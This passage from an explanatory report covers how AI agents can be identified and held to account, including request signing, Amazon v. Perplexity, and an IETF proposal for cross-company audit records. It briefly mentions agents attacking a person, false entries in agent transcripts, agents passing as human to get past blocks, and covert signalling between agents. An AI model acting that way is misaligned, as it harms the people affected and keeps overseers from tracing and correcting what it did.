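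Regulators can ask for the logs, but a person affected by the system has no general right to read them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, but a way to contest an action was clearly visible in only one. These counts don't show how common complaint procedures are, because the researchers chose documents that described agents in detail, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. The finding does support their argument that a log can be evidence in holding someone to account but isn't enough by itself.

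### How an agent can sign its web requests

Websites can get more information from Web Bot Auth, a draft technical standard for signing requests. It works in four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at its own web address.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's address and an expiry time.
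3. The request carries the signature and tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

Anyone can copy the name in a user-agent string, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. The expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse a signature copied from someone else's request.

The signature usually identifies the company that runs the agent. Its customers' agents may all sign with the same key, so the site would have to ask the company which customer sent a particular request. The company could give each customer a separate key, but then every site could recognise that customer's agent on each visit.

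The signature also does not have to cover what the agent typed into a form. With a signed request, the supplier who received the complaint in the earlier example could show that the company's agent had contacted the site. It could prove that the agent had written the exact words of the complaint only if the signature also covered a code calculated from the form's contents.

### Few agents declare themselves

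The best independent measurement is still the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of disclosure by default for 21 of the 30 agents, and found only one that signed its requests. They studied the products before Article 50 took effect and counted each one once, regardless of how many people used it.

Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that, according to Arkose Labs, 97.7% of the agent sessions the company classified as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose sells protection against bots, so it benefits if businesses worry about unidentified agents. The figure covers only sessions that Arkose recognised as an agent's, so it excludes any agents that passed for human. An agent that honestly gave its name but didn't prove it might also count as undisclosed.

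Because so few agent sessions carry a disclosure, a site can infer almost nothing from a missing one. Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, or 774 in every 1,000. At the disclosure rate it reported, 756 of these would carry no disclosure. If the other 226 sessions also carried none, they would make up 23% of the undisclosed sessions, about the same as their share of all agent sessions. But if 95% of the legitimate sessions carried a disclosure, only 39 would lack one, and the other 226 would make up 85% of the undisclosed sessions. A site could then reasonably examine undeclared agents more closely, if it could still distinguish them from people.

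Agents won't necessarily become easier to identify as more companies use them. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. Companies also have a commercial reason not to declare their agents, because a site that recognises an agent can block it.

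### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the Assistant began shopping there. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the main dispute was over Perplexity's choice not to reveal in Comet's user-agent string when the Assistant was active. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

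Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law against computer hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its income from advertising and persuading shoppers to buy more.

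In court, much of the argument was about who was visiting Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity argued that its servers therefore never access Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without making Apple the visitor.

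Amazon answered that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers were directing it. Amazon also relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had messages sent through Facebook with its users' permission but continued after Facebook told it to stop.

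On 9 March 2026, the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August. Smith and the other two judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. They treated the user as the one who gained access, using the Assistant as a tool. Power Ventures did not settle the question, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

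Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place. The judges decided only whether Amazon should have had its temporary order and sent the case back to the district court, so the lawsuit is not over.

The ruling depended on who gains access to a computer, so it doesn't give agents a general right to hide what they are. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. The reasoning also depends on Comet running on the user's own machine. A court might treat an agent like ChatGPT Agent differently, because OpenAI hosts the browser and its own servers contact the website.

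Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him but not whose it was. Amazon has the opposite problem, because it knows which customer is logged in but may not know whether the customer or Perplexity's Assistant clicked "buy". If the Assistant ordered 40 kettles by mistake, Amazon's log might show only that the customer had ordered them. The screenshots and instructions that passed through Perplexity's servers could show what went wrong, if Perplexity had kept them.

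Amazon's complaint is reasonable with respect to records, because a label would let it distinguish agents' clicks from people's. But it would also let Amazon block a competitor's agent that Amazon's own customers had chosen to use. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to justify if it also limited large sites' grounds for refusing them.

### The IETF's plan for linked records

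A label on each request still wouldn't show how a task passed from one agent to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this problem in San Francisco in November 2026, in a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT).

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, first requested an IETF session in May, aiming to form a working group. The IETF declined that request in July. The November session was still exploratory, and its agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and allotted half an hour to discussing the scope and charter of a possible group.

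*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the design behind the proposal. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have an accurate log of its own part, but the user can't tell which agent made the mistake.

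The design would link four types of record with a shared tracking number. The right-hand column applies them to the flight, with some invented details:

| Record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user asked for or approved | "Find me a cheap flight", with a limit of £200 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The user's agent passes on the £200 limit, but the agency's agent leaves it out |
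| Authorisation transition | Any change in what an agent may do | The user never approves a higher limit |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The airline issues a £900 ticket |

An auditor who combined these records could see that the limit disappeared at the agency. *Auditable Agents* measures this kind of responsibility chain, but this one would extend across companies.

Under the design, services such as the airline would also keep their own record of each request as they receive it, regardless of what the agent reports. Such records could have exposed false entries like those in OpenAI's transcripts. The design can also add evidence of which software was running when a record was made, and enter the record in a register that allows additions but no changes.

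Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators involved collude. It is also meant for investigations after the event, so it wouldn't have stopped the purchase. Their document is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and even its data field names are placeholders, so an airline can't yet buy a system that follows a finished standard.

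### The privacy objection

A tracking number that follows a task between companies could also be used to follow a person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary browsing history might show that they visited airline websites, but the agent's instructions would also reveal their medical condition, their budget and the interview they are hiding from their employer.

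Not everyone involved needs all this information. A website can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose it is, and as Flanagan points out, an airline can check that an agent has authority to buy a ticket without knowing who gave it. When companies exchange further details to establish trust, the danger is that those details may let them connect a person's activities on different sites.

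Even a label that says only "agent" can harm some users. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a shop blocked all declared agents, it would shut these customers out, and they would have a good reason to want an agent that looked human.

Supporters of logging can answer much of this by limiting who can read the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving an agent a different identifier for each service, so that a pharmacy and a recruitment site couldn't match their records. Identifiers could also be encrypted so that only a particular auditor could read them. But separate identifiers also protect harassers. If one agent harassed people on five sites, it would look like a different agent on each site until someone with access to all the identifiers connected them.

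Another answer is to keep less text. The IETF design allows the shared register to hold only a hash, a short code that is calculated from a text and changes if the text is altered. If Nadia kept a harassing message, an investigator could calculate its hash and look for a match without reading other people's conversations. The search would fail if the operator's software had changed even one word before sending the message. Somebody could also uncover a short, predictable message by hashing guesses until one matched, and the entry would still reveal when an interaction took place.

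Deleting records quickly reduces what a thief or a curious employee can find, but it also limits attribution. Six months seems a better minimum than 30 days for records of actions that affect outsiders, such as submitting a form or sending a message. There is much less reason to keep everything an agent read while helping its user choose a present.

The remaining safeguard is to release a name only in response to a valid legal request, as with a number plate. The affected party could still get useful information without the name. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an outsider may need to know only about the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and how to get the action corrected. For the supplier with the puzzling complaint, this could be a reference number and the address of a company that has to reply. When the operator is a private individual,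 the provider could pass on the complaint without naming its customer. Requiring a legal request protects people only where courts are willing to refuse unjustified ones, which is a good reason to collect less information.

### What the rules would reach if everyone obeyed

Suppose that every operator and developer complied with the disclosure and logging laws, signed its agents' web requests, and kept linked records of the kind proposed at the IETF. Some of the effects would still be hard to trace:

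| Kind of act | What the affected party or an investigator would gain | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Posting comments as an invented person | A notice that an AI wrote them | The operator's name, without a further request |
| Steering a customer towards a product | A notice that the adviser is an AI | The hidden aim, and whether the advice changed the choice |
| Submitting a form or buying something | The company behind the agent, and a chain back to the user | Whether a false statement was deliberate |
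| Reading files or public posts | A record of each request | What the agent inferred, and any reading from a stored copy |
| Asking a person to act | A notice to the person asked | Any sign of the agent for whoever the act affects |
| Signalling to another agent | The visible messages | The hidden meaning |

The rules would help most with forms, purchases and code contributions, which an agent sends to an outside service that can keep its own record. Under such rules, the Philadelphia police could have found out within days which company to ask about the tip, if they had a reason to look for it in their spam folder.

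Disclosing that an agent is an AI would help less against persuasion. Participants in the e-book experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and most still chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Disclosing the sponsor's aim would be more relevant, although the "Sponsored" labels in that experiment made no clear difference either.

An agent that reads a downloaded archive on its operator's computer would satisfy all these rules without disclosing its activity to anyone but its operator. It contacts no website that could ask for a signature and talks to nobody who would be owed a notice. If it identifies the writer of an anonymous post and its operator then goes to the writer's home, the writer will see only the operator, with nothing to show that an agent was involved.
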